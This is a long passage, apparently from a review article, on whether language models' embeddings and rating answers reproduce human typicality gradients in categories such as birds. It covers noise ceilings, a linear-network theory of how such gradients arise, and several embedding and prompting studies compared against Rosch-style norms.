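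If the model's scores also vary, for instance between training runs, the ceiling on the correlation is lower. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) estimates it as √(human reliability × model reliability). Some researchers divide the raw correlation by an estimate like this. Others, as in *Pixels over Symbols* (2026), report the raw correlation alongside the agreement between people.

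"Human-level" can also refer to a much lower standard, the agreement between a typical rater and the average of the others. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) distinguishes this from the ceiling for an ideal model. Because individuals' typicality ratings differ so much, a model could do as well as a typical rater and still be far below the ceiling.

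Noise in the human data is unlikely to explain most of the gap between people and current models in psychological experiments generally. *CogGym* (2026) compared people and models on 179 experiments for which it could estimate the reliability of the human data. Half of the participants' answers could in effect predict over 90% of the variance in the other half's, and the best models fell well short of that for text, images and video.

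A noise ceiling only predicts what would happen with more raters of the same kind. On the items they share, Rosch's rankings correlate at just 0.66 with those from Morrow and Duffy's young adults and 0.57 with those from their older adults. The two sources differ in country, instructions and date, so it is hard to say which of these explains the low correlations. A model that correlated at 0.66 with Rosch's ratings would be well below their noise ceiling but would agree with them as well as the young British adults did.

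The choice of norms can also change which method looks best. In the BERT table, the first readout does best on Rosch's ratings and worst on Morrow and Duffy's. A ranking of the words by frequency in text correlates at 0.06 with Rosch's ratings and at 0.32 with Morrow and Duffy's, so a model could score much higher on the newer norms just by ranking common words higher.

### How ordinary learning produces a gradient

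Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out why a network would develop a typicality gradient. Their network has an input for each item, a hidden layer, and an output for each property. It is linear, meaning each unit just adds up its weighted inputs. The network learns to predict each item's properties without being given the items' categories or typicality, changing its weights slightly after each prediction to reduce the error.

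If the weights start out small and change slowly, what the network learns depends on a standard piece of mathematics, the singular value decomposition of the table of items and properties. This splits the table into a sum of simpler patterns. Each pattern has a strength s, a number v for every item and a number u for every property. The table's entry for an item and a property is then

s₁ × u₁ × v₁ + s₂ × u₂ × v₂ + …

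Saxe and colleagues define an item's typicality as its v. Two rules connect the numbers within a pattern. For a table of ones and zeros,

- v of an item = (sum of u over the properties it has) / s
- u of a property = (sum of v over the items that have it) / s

An item is typical if it has the important properties, and a property is important if typical items have it. Each rule depends on the other, but the table of items and their properties determines which typicality and importance scores satisfy both.

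The earlier table of three birds, in which the penguin shares only its feathers with the others, shows how. Rosch and Mervis's method, which counts every bird equally when weighting a property, gave scores of 7 for the robin and the sparrow and 4 for the penguin. If each bird instead counts in proportion to its score, the weights become 7 + 7 + 4 = 18 for feathers, 14 each for flying and singing, and 4 for swimming. The new scores are 46 for the robin and the sparrow and 22 for the penguin. The penguin's score drops from 57% of the robin's to 48%, and after a few more rounds it settles at 45%. Scaled so that their squares add up to 1, the final scores are 0.67, 0.67 and 0.30. These are the values of v in the first pattern, so family resemblance is a first approximation to what the network learns.

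The whole table needs only two patterns:

| | Pattern 1 (s = 2.54) | Pattern 2 (s = 1.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Robin, v | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| Sparrow, v | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| Penguin, v | 0.30 | −0.95 |
| Has feathers, u | 0.65 | −0.42 |
| Flies, u | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Sings, u | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Swims, u | 0.12 | −0.77 |

The first pattern is roughly what birds are like, and the second is how the penguin differs. For whether penguins fly, the first contributes 2.54 × 0.53 × 0.30 = 0.40 and the second contributes 1.25 × 0.34 × (−0.95) = −0.40, so the sum is 0, which is the right answer.

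The network doesn't learn both patterns at once, however. The time it takes to learn a pattern is roughly proportional to 1/s, so it learns the first in about half the time it takes to learn the second. Between those two points, its prediction that penguins fly rises towards 0.4, although no example has shown a flying penguin. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children who believe that worms have bones. A network without a hidden layer ends up with the same answers, the same values of v and the same gradient, but it learns all the patterns at nearly the same rate and never makes this mistake.

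The theory also covers new facts. If the trained network learns that robins have some new property, it extends the property to another item according to

(h of the other item · h of the robin) / (length of the robin's h)²

where h is an item's activity in the hidden layer and the dot means multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding up the results. In the bird example, the sparrow gets the new property with a strength of 1 and the penguin with a strength of 0.22. If the network learns the new fact about the penguin instead, the robin and the sparrow get it with a strength of only 0.19. A fact about a typical bird spreads further through the category, as it does with people.

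These figures assume that the weights started out small. Otherwise, as Saxe and colleagues show, two networks can give identical answers with different similarities in their hidden layers. For example, tripling the hidden activity for the first pattern and dividing the corresponding output weights by three would leave every prediction about the three birds unchanged, but raise the cosine between the robin and the penguin from 0.21 to 0.76. Whether the two networks seemed to have the same categories would depend on whether a researcher compared their answers or their cosines. If both then learned a new fact about robins, the rescaled network would extend it to penguins with a strength of 0.42, compared with 0.22 in the original.

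Any system that learns to predict unevenly shared properties is likely to develop a typicality gradient, as even such a simple network does. Finding one in a large model is therefore little evidence that the model works like a human mind. Researchers need to test whether the model's gradient matches the human one and has the same consequences.

The theory partly answers Murphy and Medin's objection that similarity explains nothing until someone decides which features count, because the feature weights come from the data. The network can also find a category amid considerable noise. In one calculation, 40 items that tend to share 40 properties are enough to form a category among 1,000 items and 1,600 properties. But someone still has to choose the 1,600 properties, and the network can't add to them. A pattern corresponds to a category only if the data divide fairly cleanly into categories.

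The biggest limitation is that a robin's v is the same in every context, so the network cannot make a duck more typical than a robin when the bird is swimming. Saxe and colleagues list context and causal reasoning among the things that need a nonlinear network. Their results are a good explanation of where Rosch's ratings could come from, but they do not extend to most of the experiments on goals and background knowledge.

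### Whether a machine has concepts

Psychologists usually accept that a child has the concept of a bird after a few well-chosen questions. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains why this works. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so a short test can rule out all the likely misunderstandings. The same test proves much less about a model, which may misunderstand in ways no person would. Someone who ranks birds by typicality in the usual order almost certainly also knows that penguins are birds and can answer questions about them, but Roberts and colleagues' results show that a network can have one such ability without another.

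Scientists have long developed tests to decide what animals, infants and patients with brain damage understand. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?*, a talk from January 2026, argues that current AI models succeed and fail on such tests in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence. It suggests that these patterns may reveal something essential to human concepts that researchers had overlooked because every natural mind they had studied shared it. On this view, a model's inconsistency between tasks would count against its having concepts even if it did well on each task separately.

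Others look inside the models. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that a model has a basic kind of conceptual understanding if a single internal feature responds to the same thing under many different descriptions, and argues that language models have such features. *From Found to Designed* (2026) implies that this is not enough, because it takes concepts to be stable across occasions and individuals. It notes that only a fraction of the features found in one model reappear when researchers repeat the training. The stability requirement may be too strict, given how much two people's typicality ratings for the same category can differ.

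Part of the disagreement is about what "concept" means. The philosopher Nicholas Shea, replying to critics in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, treats it as a theoretical term that one can define in several ways. A demanding definition could require working memory, control of attention and the ability to monitor one's own thinking. A less demanding one might require only the ability to combine ideas freely, so many more systems would qualify. Neither definition mentions typicality, so a model could have concepts under either one and still rate a penguin as a more typical bird than a robin.

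## Typicality in the embeddings of language models

Researchers most often look for a typicality gradient in a language model by comparing its embeddings. For birds, they rank the birds by the cosine similarity between each bird's embedding and an embedding for the category, then compute the Spearman correlation between this ranking and human typicality norms. They usually do this for several categories and average the correlations.

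The embedding for the category can be that of the word "bird" or the average of the embeddings of all the birds on the list, which amounts to a prototype. The embeddings for the items can be static or contextual. A static embedding is the entry for a word in a fixed table, which the language model looks up first, and it is the same in every sentence. Each layer of the network then adjusts it to the surrounding words, so a contextual embedding depends on the layer and on the sentence. Researchers often use a neutral sentence such as "This is a robin." Models also split rare words into pieces, such as "ostr" and "ich", and researchers usually average the pieces' embeddings.

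The first studies used word2vec, whose embeddings are static. *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?* (Vemuri, Shah and Varma, 2024) cites an early correlation of 0.29, averaged over 16 categories. That is about halfway between the correlations for the two weakest of the invented bird rankings shown earlier. Renner and colleagues report that in 2019 Tom Heyman and Geert Heyman found poor correlations in both English and Dutch. Models that learn by predicting words, as word2vec does, did worse than an older model based on counting which words occur together.

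A database that people had built by hand did better. In WordNet, lexicographers arranged words by kind, so that "robin" is under "bird" and "bird" is under "animal". Renner and colleagues scored each item by

2 × IC(shared) / (IC(item) + IC(category))

IC, the information content, is higher for rarer concepts, and "shared" is the most specific concept that covers both the item and the category. These scores correlated at 0.45 with Rosch's ratings and at 0.47 with those of Morrow and Duffy's young adults, compared with 0.34 and 0.26 for word2vec. For any bird that WordNet lists under "bird", the shared concept is "bird", so the formula ranks these birds only by how common they are. Frequency alone barely correlates with Rosch's ratings, so much of the improvement probably comes from separating a word's senses and from giving lower scores to items that WordNet does not list under the category.

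Adding the WordNet scores to those from BERT raised the correlations to 0.53 and 0.55, because the two sets of scores have different errors. The young adults ranked the swallow 11th among birds. It ranked 5th by the WordNet scores, 22nd by the BERT scores and 11th by the two combined.

### Words, pictures and both

Vemuri and colleagues compared language models with vision models on 27 categories. Their human data are production norms from 250 people, who had 30 seconds per category. They represented each category by the average of its members' embeddings, after finding that using the category's name gave comparable results. The table gives the mean correlations for some of the models.

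| Model | Input | Mean ρ |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | words | 0.429 |
| GloVe | words | 0.421 |
| CLIP | words | 0.412 |
| Sentence-T5, largest version | words | 0.406 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 | words | 0.304 |
| word2vec | words | 0.222 |
| XLNet | words | 0.094 |
| CLIP | pictures | 0.265 |
| ViT-Huge | pictures | 0.146 |
| AlexNet | pictures | 0.140 |
| Inception v3 | pictures | 0.015 |

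Newer models were not reliably better. GloVe, a 2014 model trained on tweets, nearly matched MiniLM and clearly beat OpenAI's embedding model from 2022. AlexNet, the oldest vision model, almost matched the best one. The results also varied a good deal between categories, with a standard deviation of 0.15 for MiniLM and 0.22 for AlexNet.

For the vision models, the researchers downloaded at least 20 pictures of each item, removed the backgrounds in most categories, and averaged the pictures' embeddings. For birds, the averaged embeddings from the vision model VGG-19 gave a correlation of 0.24. When the researchers instead used one random picture per bird, the correlation averaged 0.09 over 100 attempts and ranged from −0.25 to 0.47.

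Part of the gap between words and pictures may come from the norms. People tend to name the members they encounter most. Text reflects how often people talk about each bird, but a set with 20 pictures of every bird does not. The vision models might therefore have done better against ratings of how good an example each bird is. CLIP, which learned to match pictures with their captions, did better on pictures than any model trained only on labelled pictures. But when Vemuri and colleagues used CLIP to measure how well each picture matched the category's name, the correlation fell to 0.095.

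They also combined each language model with each vision model, and the best pair, MiniLM and AlexNet, reached 0.50. This suggests that pictures add something to words, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because, for every category, the researchers chose the weights of the two models that best fitted the human data, then measured the correlation on the same data. As they point out, an extra predictor can never make such a fit worse. In a category with 25 members, adding a column of random numbers would, on average, raise a correlation of 0.43 to about 0.47. They also picked the best of many pairs, which favours pairs that scored well by chance. A fairer test would choose the weights on some items and measure the correlation on others.

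### Forty models and 1,049 items

The largest study of this kind is *From Tokens to Thoughts*, by Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. They combined Rosch's ratings from 1973 (48 items) and 1975 (552 items) with McCloskey and Glucksberg's (449 items), totalling 1,049 items in 34 categories. They tested more than 40 models, ranging from word2vec to Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and the small versions of DeepSeek-R1 from early 2025. The largest model had 72 billion parameters, the internal numbers that a network adjusts in training.

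The researchers first tested whether the models' embeddings group items into the same categories as people do. They sorted the items into as many clusters as there were human categories using k-means, which assigns each item to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats until nothing changes. They then compared the clusters with the human categories by adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and around 0 for chance agreement. The average score across models, using each model's best layer, was about 0.55. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, as good as or better than models a hundred times its size.

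The agreement is clearly above chance, but its strength is uncertain. Shani and colleagues report an average of about 0.45 for static embeddings, yet none of the 33 models in their detailed list scores above 0.29 on any of the three datasets. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, repeated the analysis on eight models with a similar clustering method and found only about 0.1 for static embeddings and between 0.30 and 0.49 for the best layers.

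For typicality, Shani and colleagues correlated each item's cosine with its category name with people's ratings. The table shows some results for static embeddings.

| Model | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, text part | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| word2vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| GloVe | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
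| Gemma 2 27B | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Most models that predict the next word, such as Llama, scored below 0.15. The paper contrasts this with 0.38 for BERT, but that figure comes from the smallest dataset, which has 48 items. On the two larger datasets, BERT scored 0.25 to 0.28 and word2vec scored highest. The correlations were also weak when the researchers translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, although the ratings still came from English speakers.

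Shani and colleagues think the difference comes from training, because BERT and word2vec learn to represent words while Llama learns to generate text. Alternatively, the static embeddings of a large model may contain little of the model's information about a word, since dozens of later layers can derive what a robin is from an embedding that does little more than identify the word. Word splitting might also matter, since Llama splits the average item into 2.2 pieces and BERT into 1.65. But Gemma splits items no more than BERT does and still scores poorly.

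Later layers did not help in this study. In the layer with the best clusters, BERT's three correlations fell to −0.12, 0.15 and 0.03, and most of the higher scores fell too. Shani and colleagues see a trade-off in which a layer that separates categories well loses the differences within them. However, they tested one layer per model, chosen for its clusters, and used one short sentence per word. Renner and colleagues collected many sentences per word and separated the word's senses. With this method, a smaller BERT did best at the tenth of its twelve layers, scoring 0.39 on Rosch's ratings. Shani and colleagues did not separate senses because they considered ambiguous words rare in their data, but by their own count the median word has two senses.

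They also seem to have ranked all the items together instead of ranking each category separately. On the 552-item dataset, they mark correlations from 0.084 upwards as statistically significant, which is the threshold for a single list of 552 items. Ranking the items together can lower the correlation. Suppose that a model orders the members of ten equally large categories exactly as people do, and that the ratings cover the same range in each category. If its cosines are higher for every fruit than for any bird, higher for every bird than for any tool, and so on, the correlation over the whole list will be only about 0.1. Real cosines overlap much more between categories, but the correlation over the whole list could still be lower than the correlations within each category.

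Bolik and colleagues used the same human data but calculated the correlations separately for each category. They tested Gemma 3 in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2. The correlations still fluctuated around zero. The main exception was crime, for which many models had a strong negative correlation and Llama a strong positive one. Mixing the categories therefore cannot fully explain the low figures. The contrast with MiniLM's 0.43 probably has more to do with training, since MiniLM's developers trained it to give sentences with similar meanings a high cosine, while nothing in the training of Llama or Gemma requires the cosine between "robin" and "bird" to measure anything in particular.

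Shani and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo-7B, through its training, using 57 versions saved between steps 1,000 and 557,000. Agreement with human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 steps and then improved slowly. Meanwhile, the layer with the best agreement moved from layer 28 or 29, near the end of the network, to layer 23. The early rise fits Saxe and colleagues' theory, in which a network learns broad distinctions before fine ones. But the analysis tracked clusters rather than typicality, so it does not show whether OLMo's typicality gradient was more human-like earlier in training.

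### Whether human categories are inefficient

The paper's boldest claim is that language models compress information into categories more efficiently than people do, while people keep "inefficient" categories because these are more useful for flexible reasoning. Shani and colleagues score any grouping of items by

L = complexity + β × distortion

where a lower L is better. Complexity is the number of bits of information that an item's group provides about which item it is:

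complexity = log₂(number of items) − average of log₂(size of the item's group)

Eight items have a complexity of 3 − 3 = 0 bits in a single group, 1 bit in two groups of four, and 3 bits in eight groups of one. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the average embedding of its group. It is zero if every item has its own group and grows as groups become larger and more mixed. The researchers set β, the weight on distortion, to 1. In every model, the clusters from k-means had a lower L than the human categories.

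But they measured the distortion of the human categories in the model's embeddings, which is exactly the quantity k-means is designed to minimize. Nobody chose Rosch's categories to be compact in Llama's embeddings. For example, suppose that each embedding is a single number, and that a model places the penguin near the fish, while people's similarity ratings place it near the birds.

| | Robin | Sparrow | Penguin | Trout | Salmon |
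|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the model | 1 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Position for people | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 9 |

People group the penguin with the robin and the sparrow. With two clusters, k-means on the model's positions groups it with the trout and the salmon. Both groupings have one group of three and one of two, so both have a complexity of 0.97 bits. On the model's positions, the distortion is 4.23 for the human grouping and 0.50 for the k-means grouping, so L is 5.20 for the human grouping and 1.47 for the k-means grouping. On people's positions, the two distortions are swapped, so the k-means grouping is the less efficient one. The comparison therefore shows only that people and the model place the penguin differently.

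The complexity term is also unfair to the human categories. For a given number of groups, complexity is highest when the groups are equally large. Rosch's ten categories from 1975 are all about the same size, so their complexity is close to the maximum of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The k-means clusters can differ in size, which lowers their complexity. This part of the score therefore reflects the length of Rosch's lists rather than how people think.

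Even comparing L between models is difficult, because L adds bits to squared distances. Doubling every number in a model's embeddings would leave the cosines unchanged but quadruple the distortion. A comparison makes sense only if the researchers first put the embeddings on a common scale.

Testing whether human categories are efficient requires measuring what they lose in terms of human perception or similarity. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) did this for colour words in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*. They modelled colour naming as communication in which a speaker names a colour they have in mind and a listener tries to reconstruct it from the word. A larger vocabulary lets the listener be more accurate but takes more bits. The colour vocabularies of the world's languages come close to the highest accuracy possible for the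 number of bits they use.

The colour distances in this work come from a standard colour space based on human perception, not from a language model. According to *Evolution and Compression in LLMs* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2025), the data include 110 languages of non-industrialised societies as well as English, and later studies found similar efficiency in words for household objects and in personal pronouns. This is good evidence against the idea that human categories are inefficient in general. A comparable test for birds and furniture could measure distortion on a map made from people's similarity ratings.

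Imel and Zaslavsky also asked 39 language models to name 330 colours with English colour terms. Many of the models used simpler naming systems than English speakers do, which partly supports the idea that models compress more. But larger models with instruction tuning (extra training to follow instructions) tended to be both more efficient and closer to English. Gemini 2.0 and Gemma 3 27B came closest to English. In this test, efficiency and similarity to humans went together, whereas Shani and colleagues treat them as opposites.

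Shani and colleagues add that compression does not seem to make models more capable. In 13 models, L had a correlation of −0.20 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, but with so few models the correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.55 in either direction to be statistically significant. Conklin (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression*, found that how close a model comes to optimal compression predicts its performance on many benchmarks. Both results can be right, because Conklin studied what a model retains from its training rather than how it groups items into categories such as birds and furniture.

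### Overlap between sparse features

The cosine may miss a human-like gradient because the individual numbers in an embedding mean little. Bolik and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite a model's internal state as a combination of a few features chosen from tens or hundreds of thousands. Researchers can often tell what a feature responds to, such as a topic or a property.

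They measured the similarity of two words by dividing the number of features active for both by the number active for at least one. If "robin" activates four features and "bird" activates five, with three in common, the similarity is 3/6, or 0.5. This resembles Rosch and Mervis's method of counting shared attributes, so one might expect it to reproduce people's ratings better than the cosine does.

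The correlations with typicality were again around zero in most categories, for all eight models and several kinds of autoencoder. The autoencoder features were usually no better than the original embeddings at recovering the categories, with best-layer scores from 0.22 to 0.47. Some autoencoders did slightly better in the three largest Gemma models. The rankings agreed much more closely with those from the model's own cosine similarities than with people's.

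A second experiment suggests why shared features may be a poor measure. Bolik and colleagues took 200 nouns and put up to five adjectives in front of each. Typically between 20% and 60% of the noun's features switched off, and more did as adjectives were added. The researchers had expected the features for "shovel" to remain active in "yellow shovel", with those for "yellow" added to them. In the middle layers, about 60% of the features that disappeared had been active earlier in the network, so the model had not necessarily lost the information. If the set of active features changes this easily, the overlap between "robin" and "bird" may depend heavily on the sentence researchers use.

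People's idea of an object can also change with an adjective, though. Medin and Shoben's students, for example, thought of a larger spoon when they read "wooden". But it is harder to see why "yellow" should change much about a shovel.

All these results come from models whose internal numbers researchers can download. The newest that Bolik and colleagues tested, Gemma 3, dates from 2025. Researchers cannot test the leading closed models this way because their developers do not release those numbers. OpenAI sells access to embeddings, which Vemuri and colleagues tested, but these come from separate models and do not show what happens inside the ones that answer questions. Outsiders can ask a closed model to rate how typical a robin is, and its answers agree with people's ratings much better than the cosines do.

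## Typicality in the answers of language models

Researchers can ask people how typical a penguin is as a bird. Early language models could not answer such questions reliably, but they could predict how a sentence would continue. In *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, Misra, Ettinger and Rayz therefore gave each model the words "A robin is a" and measured the probability of "bird". They repeated this for 565 items from Rosch's 1975 ratings.

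They measured the probability of "bird" rather than "robin" for two reasons. A common word tends to be more probable than a rare one in any sentence. And if a model splits "ostrich" into "ostr" and "ich", the second piece is almost certain after the first, which inflates the probability of the whole sentence.

The models were GPT, GPT-2, BERT and several relatives of BERT, all from 2018 to 2020. Their probabilities correlated with Rosch's ratings at 0.24 to 0.41, and larger models mostly had higher correlations. For comparison, Misra and colleagues built a program that only counts sequences of up to five words in Wikipedia. It had the lowest correlation, but those of several smaller models were only slightly higher. Some of the models' agreement with people may therefore come from common word sequences.

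The same study tested whether models, like people, extend a new fact to a whole category more readily when the fact is about a typical member. The researchers measured the probability of "All birds can dax" after "Robins can dax", using made-up words like "dax" so that the models could not rely on facts they had already learned. A high probability could still reflect only a tendency to repeat phrases, so they also measured the probability of the same property for an unrelated category, such as fruit, and scrambled the words of the opening sentence to see whether its meaning mattered. These two checks accounted for 43% of the variation in the scores. After the researchers controlled for both, the scores correlated with Rosch's ratings at 0.27 to 0.45, and larger models did no better than small ones.

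In both tests, the models separated typical from atypical members less sharply than people do. Misra and colleagues concluded that text alone is not enough to learn human-like typicality. That was reasonable for the models of the time, but later models, also trained mainly on text, do much better when researchers ask them for ratings.

### Asking for a rating

In February 2023, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, Heyman and Heyman gave it lists of category members and asked it to rate the typicality of each, much as human raters do. Their paper, *The impact of ChatGPT on human data collection* (2023), compares the answers with Morrow and Duffy's English norms and with Dutch norms from psychology students, entering the Dutch items in English translation. The table gives Spearman correlations for some of the categories. The last column shows results for the best method of Renner and colleagues, which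 combined BERT with WordNet.

| Category | ChatGPT, Dutch norms | ChatGPT, English norms (young adults) | BERT with WordNet, same English norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musical instruments | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Fruit | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Vehicles | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Vegetables | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Mean of all categories | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

ChatGPT's lead over BERT with WordNet is small, but Renner and colleagues could choose the best of many methods, while Heyman and Heyman used ChatGPT's first set of answers.

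The Dutch norms include individual ratings from 28 students per category, so Heyman and Heyman could treat ChatGPT as a 29th rater. Its ratings agreed with the group's average better than any student's did for musical instruments, but worse than any student's did for birds. Across all categories, its agreement was slightly below that of the average student. ChatGPT was therefore roughly "human-level" in early 2023 by the standard of a single rater, which is a low one.

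When the researchers repeated the task a few days later, ChatGPT's new ratings correlated with its old ones at about 0.85. People's ratings correlate with their own at 0.87 after a day. Averaging several runs would remove some of this noise. If the errors in different runs are independent, averaging ten runs should raise the correlation between ChatGPT's ratings and the young adults' from 0.64 to about 0.69. (These two figures compare the ratings themselves rather than ranks.)

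In *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model* (2025), Gupta, Haarer and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to rate typicality from 1 to 10, and averaged the ratings over ten runs. They told the model to answer as a 35-year-old living in a particular country and explained what typicality is. They covered eight categories, including animals, fruits and vehicles, in five languages. The human data were production norms, which researchers had collected in different ways in each country.

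| Language | Who produced the norms | Time per category | Estimated share of training text | Mean ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 200 students | 30 seconds | 2.9% | 0.74 |
| English | 246 adults | 30 seconds | 28% | 0.69 |
| German | 20 people | no limit | 1.8% | 0.46 |
| Spanish | 284 students | 60 seconds | 2.8% | 0.44 |
| Portuguese | over 300 children aged 3 to 12 | 30 to 90 seconds | 2.3% | 0.17 |

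The amount of training text does not explain the order, since French did best despite having about a tenth as much text as English. The quality of the norms probably explains some of it. The German norms come from only 20 people, so many items must have nearly equal counts, which makes their ranks unreliable. The Portuguese comparison is between a simulated 35-year-old and children.

But the children cannot fully explain the Portuguese result. When Gupta and colleagues compared the model's Portuguese answers with the norms from the other four countries, every correlation was below 0.39, whereas its answers in the other languages all correlated with the American norms at more than 0.58. The Portuguese answers themselves therefore seem unusual. These comparisons use only the 6 to 15 items per category that all five norms share, so the exact figures are uncertain.

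More worryingly, the model's answers in Spanish agreed better with Americans (above 0.58) than with Spaniards (0.44). This could mean that it uses an American gradient whatever country it is told to imagine. But the same limitation applies here, because the figure for Spaniards covers every item in the Spanish norms, many of them rarer and harder to rank than the shared ones.

GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated with production norms at 0.69, which is also higher than one might expect from typicality ratings. In Uyeda and Mandler's data, people's ratings correlated with production counts at only 0.55 on average. The categories and dates differ, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings may partly measure how easily an item comes to mind rather than how good an example it is.

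### Why ratings agree better than cosines

The best embeddings that Vemuri and colleagues tested reached about 0.43 against the same American production norms, although over 27 categories rather than eight. One possible reason for the gap is that newer and larger models have learned more. Another is that a question specifies which comparison to make. The cosine between "orange" and "fruit" combines every way in which the two words are alike, and "orange" is also a colour. A prompt that asks how typical an orange is of fruit makes the relevant meaning clear.

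*Uncovering the Semantics of Concepts Using GPT-4* (Le Mens, Kovács and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence for the second explanation. The study used longer texts instead of single words. One task was to rate how typical 1,000 books, half of them mysteries, were of the mystery genre, based on short descriptions. Another was to rate how typical 900 tweets by members of the US Congress were of the Democratic Party. About 10 people rated each book and about 15 rated each tweet. The table gives the correlations with their average ratings.

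| Method | All books | Mysteries only | All tweets | Democrats' tweets only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked for a rating | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5, asked for a rating | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| GPT-3 (the Curie version), asked for a rating | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| OpenAI embeddings, cosine with the category's average | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI embeddings, classifier trained on a million tweets | – | – | 0.66 | 0.47 |
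| BERT, cosine with the category's average | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| BERT, trained further on labelled texts | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

A method can score well in the columns for all books and all tweets just by telling members from non-members. For example, it could give every mystery 80 and every other book 20, without ranking any mystery above another. The members-only columns are the relevant ones for a typicality gradient, and GPT-4's figures there are 0.69 and 0.42, compared with 0.90 and 0.85 in the columns for all books and all tweets.

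In the two rows for OpenAI's embeddings, the cosine reached 0.16 on Democrats' tweets. A classifier using the same embeddings reached 0.47, slightly more than GPT-4, after it learned from other tweets which numbers in the embeddings distinguish the parties. The embeddings therefore contained the information, but the cosine gave it too little weight, so Murphy and Medin's objection to similarity applies here too.

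Asking a model for typicality ratings works only if it can follow the instruction. More than 90% of the GPT-3 model's ratings of tweets were exactly 50. Another GPT-3 model could not give usable ratings, but Le Mens and colleagues got excellent results from it after training it further. Poor ratings may understate what a model has learned. So may the cosines of the larger open models in Shani and colleagues' study, which barely correlated with typicality. Comparing ratings and cosines from one model on the same words would test this directly. Most of the comparisons here use different models as well as different measures.

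### Norms in the training data

Another possible explanation for the high correlations is that the models were trained on the human ratings. Rosch published her ratings in 1975, many newer norms are online, and models train on much of what is online. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o-mini may have been trained on the norms they used. OpenAI does not disclose its training data, so outsiders cannot check.

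GPT-4 could not have memorised people's ratings of the tweets, because the politicians posted them in 2023 and its main training data ended in September 2021. It still agreed with the ratings fairly well. ChatGPT's results for birds are also evidence against simple copying. The Dutch norms cover both birds and musical instruments, so a model that had memorised them should have done well on both, but ChatGPT scored 0.27 on birds and 0.93 on instruments. Partial memory is harder to rule out, especially for famous items. Models are also trained on many textbooks that describe the robin as a typical bird and the penguin as an atypical one. Repeating this is not quite the same as copying norms, since people also learn some of their categories from what others say, but it makes the robin a poor test item.

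The safest test uses unpublished data. For *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) asked 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs, fir trees and drinking glasses, and did not release the lists before testing eight open models. Six were language models from the Llama and Mistral families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and the other two could also process pictures.

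For each thing, the researchers took the kinds that came to people's minds most and least readily, and tested which of the two made a sentence such as "a shot glass is a type of glass" more probable. Guessing would be right half the time. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, was right for 73% of the things for which people had listed at most five kinds, but for only 61% of those with more than ten. The other models ranged from 42% to 72%. Llama also did better when one kind clearly came to mind more readily than the other (70%) than when the two were close (59%), so its probabilities reflect the human order to some extent.

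Agreement was even lower when the models made their own lists. The best model, Mistral's Nemo 12B, included 24% of the five kinds that came most readily to Italians' minds. It did better than usual for dogs, matching people on the labrador, German shepherd and golden retriever, but it listed the beagle and Siberian husky instead of the dachshund and chihuahua. To judge how low 24% is, we would need to know how much the lists of two groups of Italians overlap.

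The models also made up names, and about a third of their answers never occur in a large collection of Italian text. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, listed a geranium with rosemary leaves and a candelabrum with 13 arms. It seems to have taken the pattern of a real name, such as "five-armed candelabrum", and filled in other words. Some of these expressions describe possible objects, such as a dresser for toys, but they are closer to Barsalou's ad hoc categories than to kinds that Italians already know.

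Models do well on published norms and badly on the unpublished ones used by Pedrotti and colleagues, but this is weak evidence that they have memorised the published ones. Pedrotti and colleagues also used a different language, smaller models and more specific categories. Their choice test scored the whole sentence, so a rare or oddly spelled name could lower the probability of a very typical item, a problem Misra and colleagues had tried to avoid. It would be much more informative to collect new ratings for birds and furniture and test the same models on both these and the old norms.

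### Ratings from newer models

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini are several generations old. Results from 2026 suggest that newer models are good at judgements related to typicality, but not always better than older ones. These results do not cover the classic norms.

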